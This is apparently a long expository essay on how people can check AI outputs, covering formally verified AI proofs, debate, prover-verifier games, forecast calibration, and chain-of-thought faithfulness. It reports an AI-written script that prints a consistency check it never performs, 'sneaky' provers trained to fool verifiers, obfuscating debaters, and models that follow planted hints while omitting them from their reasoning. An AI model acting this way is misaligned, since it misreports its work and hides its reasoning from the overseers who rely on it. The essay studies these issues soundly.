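In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean check covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that it did.

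### Two AI proofs of 2026

Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the best known exponent was about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible methods, compared with 8 by the schoolbook method.

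The result has two halves, which need different evidence. Showing that 9/4 is achievable requires only one method that achieves it. Several mathematicians soon proved this half in their own ways, as Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) gives a human-written account with an explicit algorithm. The other half is that no method can do better, including methods nobody has thought of. A single example can't prove this half, which rests on a 111-page paper and a Lean proof.

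The Lean theorem and the paper's theorem differ slightly. According to Maier, the Lean version covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, and gives their exponent as 9/4. The paper's version also allows division, and it gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for every matrix size. The Lean theorem leaves out these minimums. Allowing division hardly affects the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite number systems can avoid division without raising the exponent. But anyone citing the minimum for 100 × 100 matrices has to rely on the paper.

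Outsiders can repeat the machine check without understanding the proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that Go Check Yourself rebuilt 592 of the release's Lean files and ran them through two separate checkers, which accepted them.

The wording of a theorem is harder to judge when the theorem is about physics. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a machine-checked AI proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. Lean can confirm that an object with certain properties exists, but people who know the physics have to judge whether those properties make it Yang–Mills theory.

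The experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, withheld the proof from the public while they reviewed it. Their statements in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describe what they examined beyond the machine check. The hard question, in their view, was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They compared the formal definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checked that the Lean proof matched the informal write-up.

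The Lean theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them, which showed that the theory was the right one. The committee also found that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on, a fault that a proof-checking kernel can't detect.

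Mathematicians want a proof to help them understand a result as well as guarantee that it is true. An AI-generated, formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared on 20 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, says in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It expects that acceptance to take a long struggle.

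### Tests and compliance certificates

Most people who ask an AI to write a program check it with tests rather than a proof. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right one. Suppose an assistant writes a program to calculate doses of the children's painkiller from earlier. The dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, and the leaflet caps it at 1,000 milligrams, but the program only multiplies the weight by 10. Tests with children of 12, 24 and 30 kilograms all pass because their doses are below the cap, so they don't reveal that the program would give a 120-kilogram adult 1,200 milligrams.

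A proof can cover every input. In a talk, Lean's chief architect described how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). The new version passed the test suite. The AI then proved that compressing any data under about a gigabyte and decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level.

No number of tests could match that guarantee. But a "compressor" that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover whether files get smaller, whether other programs can open them, or what happens to a damaged file. Ordinary tests are a good way to check the first two, so they are still useful.

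Compliance certificates apply the same idea to decisions under rules. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an authority publish a rule in a form that a computer can evaluate. An AI system would return its output with a machine-checkable proof that the output follows the rule. Before anyone acts on the output, the user would record a commitment to the question, rule, output and proof in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. An auditor could later confirm that the proof existed before the output was used. One of their three case studies is a tax calculation.

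Such a certificate can show that a tax bill follows from the declared income and the published formula, but not that the taxpayer declared all her income or that the formula matches the law. Avni and colleagues exclude both problems from their scheme, along with any output in ordinary prose.

### Most claims have no formal version

Excluding ordinary prose leaves out most of what people ask an assistant. In the example of the painkiller and the blood thinner, a pharmacists' body could publish a rule that flags the pair, and a program could prove that the assistant applied it. But the rule would still rest on medical evidence, such as trials, that a proof checker can't supply. To formalise "dangerous", someone would also have to choose how much extra risk of bleeding counts, for which patients and at which doses. The assistant's advice that the pain relief isn't worth the risk has no formal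 version that everyone would accept.

Bowers and Ludäscher know this and suggest weaker forms of evidence for such cases. Their example is *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case about whether a disability-rights campaigner could sue a hotel over its website when she never meant to stay there. An AI read 164 pages of briefs and turned them into a diagram of 40 arguments, with 52 links marking attacks between arguments and 40 marking support. Software can then work out which sets of arguments can together withstand the attacks.

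The AI also wrote a script to check the diagram. The script confirms that each of the 92 links joins two arguments that exist. It then prints a message that the order of the briefs is consistent, but the published code never compares the order of anything, so it would print the same message for any diagram. A reader who ran the script and saw the tick marks could wrongly conclude that the order had been checked.

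Even a perfect script would have checked only the form of the diagram. A lawyer would still have to read the briefs to see whether the 40 summaries are fair and whether the AI left out an argument that matters. The diagram makes this easier because she can dispute one link at a time. Bowers and Ludäscher claim only that such evidence shows that a conclusion is defensible, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that a number is prime.

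### Proof by questioning

A reader who can't check a claim directly may still be able to check it by asking questions. Imagine a colour-blind woman with two balls that look identical to her. A friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. The chance that he gets through 20 rounds by guessing is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million.

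Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, with the friend as the prover and the woman as the verifier. It must have two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, at least with high probability. Soundness means that a false claim rarely passes, whatever the prover does. In this game, an honest prover always succeeds, and a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. A cleverer liar does no better, because the coin tosses are secret. This makes interactive proofs attractive for checking AI systems that know more than their users.

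Like a Lean theorem, the game can prove a different claim from the one the checker has in mind. If one ball has a scratch that the woman hasn't noticed, her friend can pass every round even if both balls are red. He has proved only that he can tell the balls apart, but she takes this as proof that their colours differ.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), applies interactive proofs to trained models. A user can't infer much about a particular answer from a model's average accuracy, so a self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed verification program that it is correct. The program is sound, meaning that it is unlikely to accept a wrong answer, and this holds for every input and every model, including a badly trained or dishonest one. Training affects only how often the model succeeds in proving its correct answers.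 If a proof fails, the user knows that the answer is unproved.

They tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 8051 and 415, the answer is 83. The model must also supply two numbers, here 39 and −2, that satisfy 39 × 415 − 2 × 8051 = 83. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 83 divides both 8051 and 415. The equation implies that any number dividing both must also divide 83, so no common divisor can be larger. This proof takes a single message, the simplest kind of interaction.

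A small model that learned from examples of accepted proofs gave the right divisor almost every time but proved it only about 60% of the time. When the training examples also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation, it proved its answer about 96% of the time. The method depends on somebody having a sound verifier for the task, and for most questions nobody does.

### Training a prover against a verifier

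If nobody can write a sound verifier, a model might learn to be a reasonably good one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school maths problems with known answers. A large language model, the prover, wrote out solutions, and a far smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

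In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on solutions whose correctness they knew, then trained the prover in two roles. Both roles earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The researchers added solutions from both roles to the training data for the next round's verifier. In effect, the helpful role trained for completeness while the sneaky role attacked the verifier's soundness.

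Over the training rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also gave the solutions to people who had little time to check them. These people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as its training went on, although they had taken no part in the training themselves. But when a prover was trained only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as they did with those of a less heavily trained model.

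The prover trained only for correctness solved more problems than the one that learned to write clear solutions. The sneaky solutions also got better at fooling people as training went on. A developer would release only the helpful role, but the result shows that the learned verifier's soundness has to be tested. The verifier had resisted the attacks that this prover found, but it has no equivalent of the coin tosses, which work against every possible dishonest prover.

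The experiment also needed problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to tell the helpful role from the sneaky one. Such answers are available for grade-school maths but not for advice on whether to sue a hotel.

### Two models argue and a judge decides

Debate is meant to work without known answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models take opposing sides of a question and make short statements in turn, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one of their examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that a fast service takes only two weeks. The person may not have thought about passports, but can find out with a phone call whether one would arrive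 in time.

The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. It also relies on the debaters to find the point that matters. Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, each of which depends on ten more, for six levels. A judge who checked the whole bottom level would have to check a million claims. In a debate, the opponent picks one claim to dispute at each level, so the judge follows a single path and checks only the claim at the end. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge with limited computing power could settle a far larger class of problems this way than by reading a written proof alone.

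The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, took turns choosing the six pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debater arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change their values, which helped the judge a great deal.

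Akbir Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used questions about short stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each argued for its assigned answer over several rounds and could quote from the story. Software marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judge knew which were real.

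When judges saw only the question and the two answers, model judges were right 48% of the time, about as often as guessing, and human judges 60%. After a debate, the model judges were right 76% of the time and the human judges 88%. Judges were also more accurate after a debate than after what Khan and colleagues called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an answer assigned at random.

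They then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating many candidate arguments and keeping the one that a model judge found most convincing. Although this selection never used the right answers, judges became more accurate, because the added skill helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent. Consultancy lacks this protection because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time and has no opponent to rebut it, however persuasive it becomes. An assistant's ordinary explanation is one-sided in the same way.

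These conditions favoured debate, because the judge lacked information that the debaters had and a verified quotation could supply it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat consultancy, and on reading questions where the story was hidden from the judge, it also beat letting the judge answer alone. Results were mixed on tasks such as maths and logic, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was less capable, and quotations can't teach a judge to follow a proof that is beyond her.

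Debate can also help people judge claims outside fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19. Those who read a debate between two models were up to about ten percentage points more accurate than those who consulted one model. People whose prior beliefs contradicted the evidence gained less.

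A dishonest debater can also win by making its argument too complicated to refute. It might split a false claim into a hundred smaller ones that each look plausible, and hide the error in one of them. The honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error in a reasonable time. The judge then has only a vague objection to weigh against a detailed argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each smaller claim without having to find the flaw, and the prover must then challenge one of those probabilities. The paper proves that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller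 claims don't greatly change the main answer. A long mathematical proof, for example, might violate that assumption, because one wrong step invalidates the whole argument.

The success of oversight also depends on the gap in ability between the models. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. In chess, a 400-point gap means the stronger player would be expected to score about 91%. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in a game where the weaker model had to spot a back door in computer code. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

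A weaker judge therefore gains most when both sides are about equally skilled and the dispute depends on something she can check herself. In a debate about the two medicines, that might be a sentence in the leaflet. If the dispute depends on whether a trial's statistical method was sound, she will probably side with whichever model explains the method better.

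## Opinions and forecasts: confidence, track record and consistency

A patient may ask an assistant whether she will be able to stop taking her blood thinner by March, or whether a week of pain relief is worth a small risk of bleeding. A leaflet or proof cannot settle either question. If the assistant makes many medical forecasts, people can count how many come true. No later outcome can show whether the relief was worth the risk, but people can check the facts behind the advice and see whether it changes when they reword the question.

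### Scoring forecasts

If an assistant gives each of ten events a 90% chance and seven happen, it was badly calibrated on those ten, because about nine should have happened. Forecasters usually measure such errors with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes.

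| Forecast for every event | Seven that happened | Three that didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 | 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 | 2.50 ÷ 10 = 0.25 |
| 70% | 7 × 0.3² = 0.63 | 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 | 2.10 ÷ 10 = 0.21 |

The assistant's 90% forecasts scored no better than saying 50% for every event would have. Nearly all of their penalty came from the three events that didn't happen.

A forecaster can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The q(1 − q) part comes from uncertainty about the event and doesn't depend on p. The (p − q)² part is zero only if the forecaster says q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7 it is 0.04, which is the gap between the two scores in the table. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

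A well-calibrated forecaster may still not be much use. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which three won't happen. Researchers measure how well a forecaster separates the two groups with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, counting ties as half. A forecaster who always says 70% gets 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the maximum is 1.

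Ten forecasts are also too few to judge a forecaster by. Even if all ten events were independent and each really had a 90% chance, seven or fewer would happen about 7% of the time. With a hundred such events, the chance that seventy or fewer would happen is below one in a million.

### Asking a model how sure it is

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. The model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so only testing can show whether the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

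ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. Some were about things the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Someone who guessed every answer and always said 25% would get a Brier score of about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the models scored worse than the guesser would have. They could still have got far more answers right, because a model that is right 80% of the time but always says 100% scores 0.20.

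In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. A user who took the 98% literally would expect one wrong answer in fifty and get about nine. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy.

An overconfident model may still give higher probabilities to the answers it gets right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave each a probability and then tried to settle them. The researchers dropped 13 that were already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model's average probability was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored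 by saying 50% every time.

Its AUROC, though, was 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these ratings to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many conjectures would be settled. Some of the overconfidence may come from the way the list was made, because a model that overrates some problems and underrates others will mostly list the ones it overrates. But this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 62% and 10%.

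On some tasks, a model's stated confidence doesn't even help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing a writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident on average than others, so the confidence figure mainly indicated which model had produced it. This was a case study of one odd task, and I wouldn't expect confidence to be as uninformative on every subject.

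### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Engineers who can see a model's token probabilities can compute a confidence score without asking the model for one. Kim and Kang (*Same Answer, Different Confidence*, 2026) used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. This score measures how likely the model is to produce those words at that point in the text, which isn't the same as how likely the answer is to be true.

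Kim and Kang tested this on five small open models by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The order of the scores also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it ranked the answers better than token probabilities did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. This is probably part of the reason published comparisons of the two methods disagree.

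Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes up. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students put each question to a model 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

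Agreement correlated with correctness for every model and question set, but only weakly. Asking one model 50 times doesn't produce 50 independent answers, because any misconception affects all of them. Some of the agreement came only from the position of the options. GPT-4.1 is old by now, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check on three newer Claude models. Some of the GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

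Developers can train models to give better confidence figures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines two of these methods by averaging the stated confidence of the answers that agree. Training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 18 to 10 percentage points on data like that used in training. On unfamiliar data, the gap fell from 31 to 18 points, which is about what it was on familiar data before training.

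### Grading that rewards guessing

Overconfidence seems to come partly from how developers train and test models. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibrated afterwards. This stage of training rewards a model for outputs that score well.

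Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

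One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the question, then give one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is exactly 90% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for "I don't know", so answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

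Some tests now penalise mistakes. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a wrong answer cancels out a right one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. A model should therefore answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, so it got at most 4% of all questions wrong. A user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a mistake might prefer it to Claude Fable 5.2.

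### Where AI forecasters stand

A forecast about next month has an advantage over an ordinary test question, because the answer can't be in the training data. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.102, which was 0.017 worse than theirs, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

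However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but admits that the comparison gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but its objection is fair.

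Another complaint concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026 no entrant had clearly beaten that price once chance was allowed for, and 442 had done worse. The superforecasters hadn't clearly beaten it either. A system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price, without adding any information to it.

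The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the site's ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own points system. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. A gap of 0.26 could easily be chance, although that doesn't prove the teams were equally good. Four of the professionals individually beat every bot.

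A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so "AI forecasters match experts" is true only of the best systems. Their record doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot's forecast about March is reliable. Ordinary chatbots may soon match today's best systems, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised ones.

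Alexander's bigger question is how far the record extends to other kinds of forecast. Around late 2025, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to think the systems are improving at these but are still behind superforecasters. Alexander also says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In his example from summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

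### Is a good record enough?

Suppose an assistant has an excellent record on the relevant kind of question, but nobody can follow how it reaches its answers. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend relying on such a process in the case of computer simulations, which take far more steps than a person could check. Their view, computational reliabilism, applies Goldman's theory of justified belief, so a researcher may believe a result if the simulation is right most of the time. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends this view to algorithms generally and rejects the idea that justification requires showing how the algorithm works.

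Durán and Formanek also borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good cup tomorrow is more likely if today's good cup came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable machine made it by luck. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking it is. Having such reasons deals with part of the worry about Norman, the clairvoyant who had no evidence for his power.

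They name four sources of such reasons. Researchers can check that the software does the intended calculation and that its results match the world, see whether quite different models give the same result, look at the history of successes and failures, and ask experts. Forecasting tournaments, for example, check results against the world. Agreement between models is weaker evidence for AI systems, because it counts most when the models differ, and the shared wrong answers Ding found suggest that language models often don't differ enough.

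An assistant's record on past questions may not show how reliable it is on a new one. It might be right about 99% of the drug pairs in a test because the testers chose common drugs, and be much worse on a drug approved last month. A reliabilist can reply that the assistant is reliable only for the sort of question it was tested on. But then the user has to know whether her question is of that sort, and she may be asking the assistant because she can't tell.

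A reliability figure alone also gives a patient little to contest. If an insurer refuses to pay for a safer painkiller because its records show that she has never had a stomach ulcer, she can reply that she had one in 2019. If the insurer says only that its system is right about 95% of claims, she can reply only that hers may be among the other 5%, which the insurer already accepts. She could dispute the 95% by asking who measured it and on which patients, but an auditor with the data can do that much better than a patient who knows only her own case.

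### Facts and weights in a value judgement

The advice that a week of pain relief isn't worth the risk of bleeding depends on both the facts and how the assistant weighs them. Suppose a week of the painkiller would cause a serious bleed in 3 of every 1,000 patients like her (an invented figure). She or her doctor could check such a figure against trials. If the assistant weighs the average harm against the average benefit, its advice implies that a serious bleed is at least 333 times as bad as a week without relief.

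She might find that obviously true, or be in so much pain that she disagrees. No trial can determine which ratio is right. But if the real risk is 3 in 100,000, the same advice implies a ratio of more than 33,000, and she may well reject it even though her values haven't changed. Some people would refuse to measure pain and bleeding on one scale, but they would also want the right figure for the risk.

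### Does the advice stay the same?

People can check whether an assistant weighs options consistently, even though no outcome can show whether it weighed them correctly. If the assistant says "no" when she asks whether to take the painkiller, it shouldn't also say "no" when she asks whether to go without it. Its advice also shouldn't change if she lists the options in reverse order or rewords the question without changing the facts. Vardi and Sedoc base their grades for recommendations on tests of this kind.

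*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more reasoning made models' moral verdicts only slightly steadier. The study put 1,200 scenarios to three reasoning models in three formats. It also searched their written reasoning for signs of checking, such as comparing the conclusion with the facts or reconsidering a first impression.

Users can challenge an answer as well as reword the question. *Certainty robustness* (2026) examines whether models keep their answers when a prompt challenges them. A fair test of advice needs two kinds of challenge. If a user only says "I think you're wrong", the model should keep its advice because nothing relevant has changed, but it should change the advice if she says that her doctor took her off the blood thinner last month. A model that never changes its advice would get full marks on a test with only the first kind of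 challenge.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

Sensible people can disagree on hard moral questions, so some researchers grade a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think good reasoning should include or avoid. A model can earn a high score whichever verdict it reaches. Scores on maths, coding and science tests didn't predict how well models did on MoReBench. The models' reasoning also leaned towards particular moral theories, such as the view that each act should be judged by its total effect on happiness.

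People can use such a list to spot an answer about the painkiller that never mentions the patient's pain. But the list can't show them how much the pain should count, and the experts' own views affect what goes on it.

A low score may also reflect how the researchers asked the questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) divides moral reasoning into four abilities and finds that even some smaller models do well on them when researchers elicit those abilities better. It responds to sceptical studies, including those by Haas and colleagues and Snoswell and colleagues, who argue that acceptable outputs aren't enough to show moral understanding.

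*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives the sceptics some support. It classified the moral language of 13 models on a six-stage scale of moral development that psychologists made for people. Nearly all the answers fell in the top two stages, where people appeal to general principles rather than to rules or punishment. This hardly varied with the dilemma, the prompt or the size of the model. In some models, the stated justification did not match the action the model chose.

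Those models would pass a test for consistent moral language. A model whose answers appeal to equal respect for persons in every dilemma may still choose differently when someone swaps the genders of the people in a trolley problem. Stable verdicts are better evidence than stable language because they rule out some irrelevant influences on the choice. But they don't show whether the model weighs the relevant considerations correctly, or whether the reasons it gives affected its choice.

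## Written reasoning and the computation behind the answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer but doesn't always influence it. The answer may depend on the text, so that different text would have led to a different answer, or it may already be fixed when the model starts to write. The model can write the same text in either case.

### Through the text or around it

Something in the prompt can reach the answer by two paths:

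- prompt → chain of thought → answer
- prompt → answer

Suppose the medicines assistant reasons before it answers, and the user has written that she is worried. If the word "worried" directly makes the network more likely to answer "no" as it produces the answer, without acting through the written reasoning, the reasoning may contain no trace of that influence.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them in only one direction, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought at some point. It also warns that people may not be able to understand the written steps, because a model could in principle give the words completely different meanings.

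In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) use the two paths to define three requirements for faithful reasoning. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

The text is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. This uncertainty is the entropy H(A | C), measured in bits, where A is the answer and C is the written reasoning. Someone who reads only the reasoning and finds "yes" and "no" equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty left, while someone who is 95% sure of "no" has about 0.29 bits.

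The written reasoning C is complete if a reader who has it would learn almost nothing more about the answer A by also seeing the prompt P, so that the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. If seeing the word "worried" in the prompt makes the answer "no" easier to predict than it was from the reasoning alone, the reasoning has left something out.

An AI system's written reasoning is necessary to its answer if changing the reasoning changes the answer. Researchers can't tell this from a transcript alone, so they have to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

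A chain of thought could meet all three requirements and still mislead its reader. The word "worried" might lead the model to write only about dangers, and that one-sided reasoning might then produce the "no". The user's tone would have affected the answer entirely through the written reasoning, but she wouldn't learn from reading it that her tone mattered. Showing that an answer depends on the reasoning is therefore only part of showing that the reasoning is a faithful account.

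### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. The test predated models trained specifically to produce long reasoning, so it was unclear whether these newer "reasoning models" would do better.

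Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In this kind of test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question without a hint, then ask it again with one, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor indicates C. If the model's answer changes from D to C, the hint is very probably the reason. The researchers then know one cause of the answer, which they almost never know otherwise, and can look for it in the chain of thought.

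Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For the more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the correct answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average much longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also seemed to mention hints less often on harder questions.

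Anthropic then tried to raise the rate. Its researchers suspected that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also disclose more in it, so they trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems and rewarded it for correct answers. Disclosure rose quickly at first, by 63% of its starting level on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training didn't raise it further.

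In another experiment, the researchers planted wrong hints and rewarded the models for following them. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the set-ups they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk. The hint points to fish, which is wrong, and the chain of thought contains a long argument for fish that never mentions the hint.

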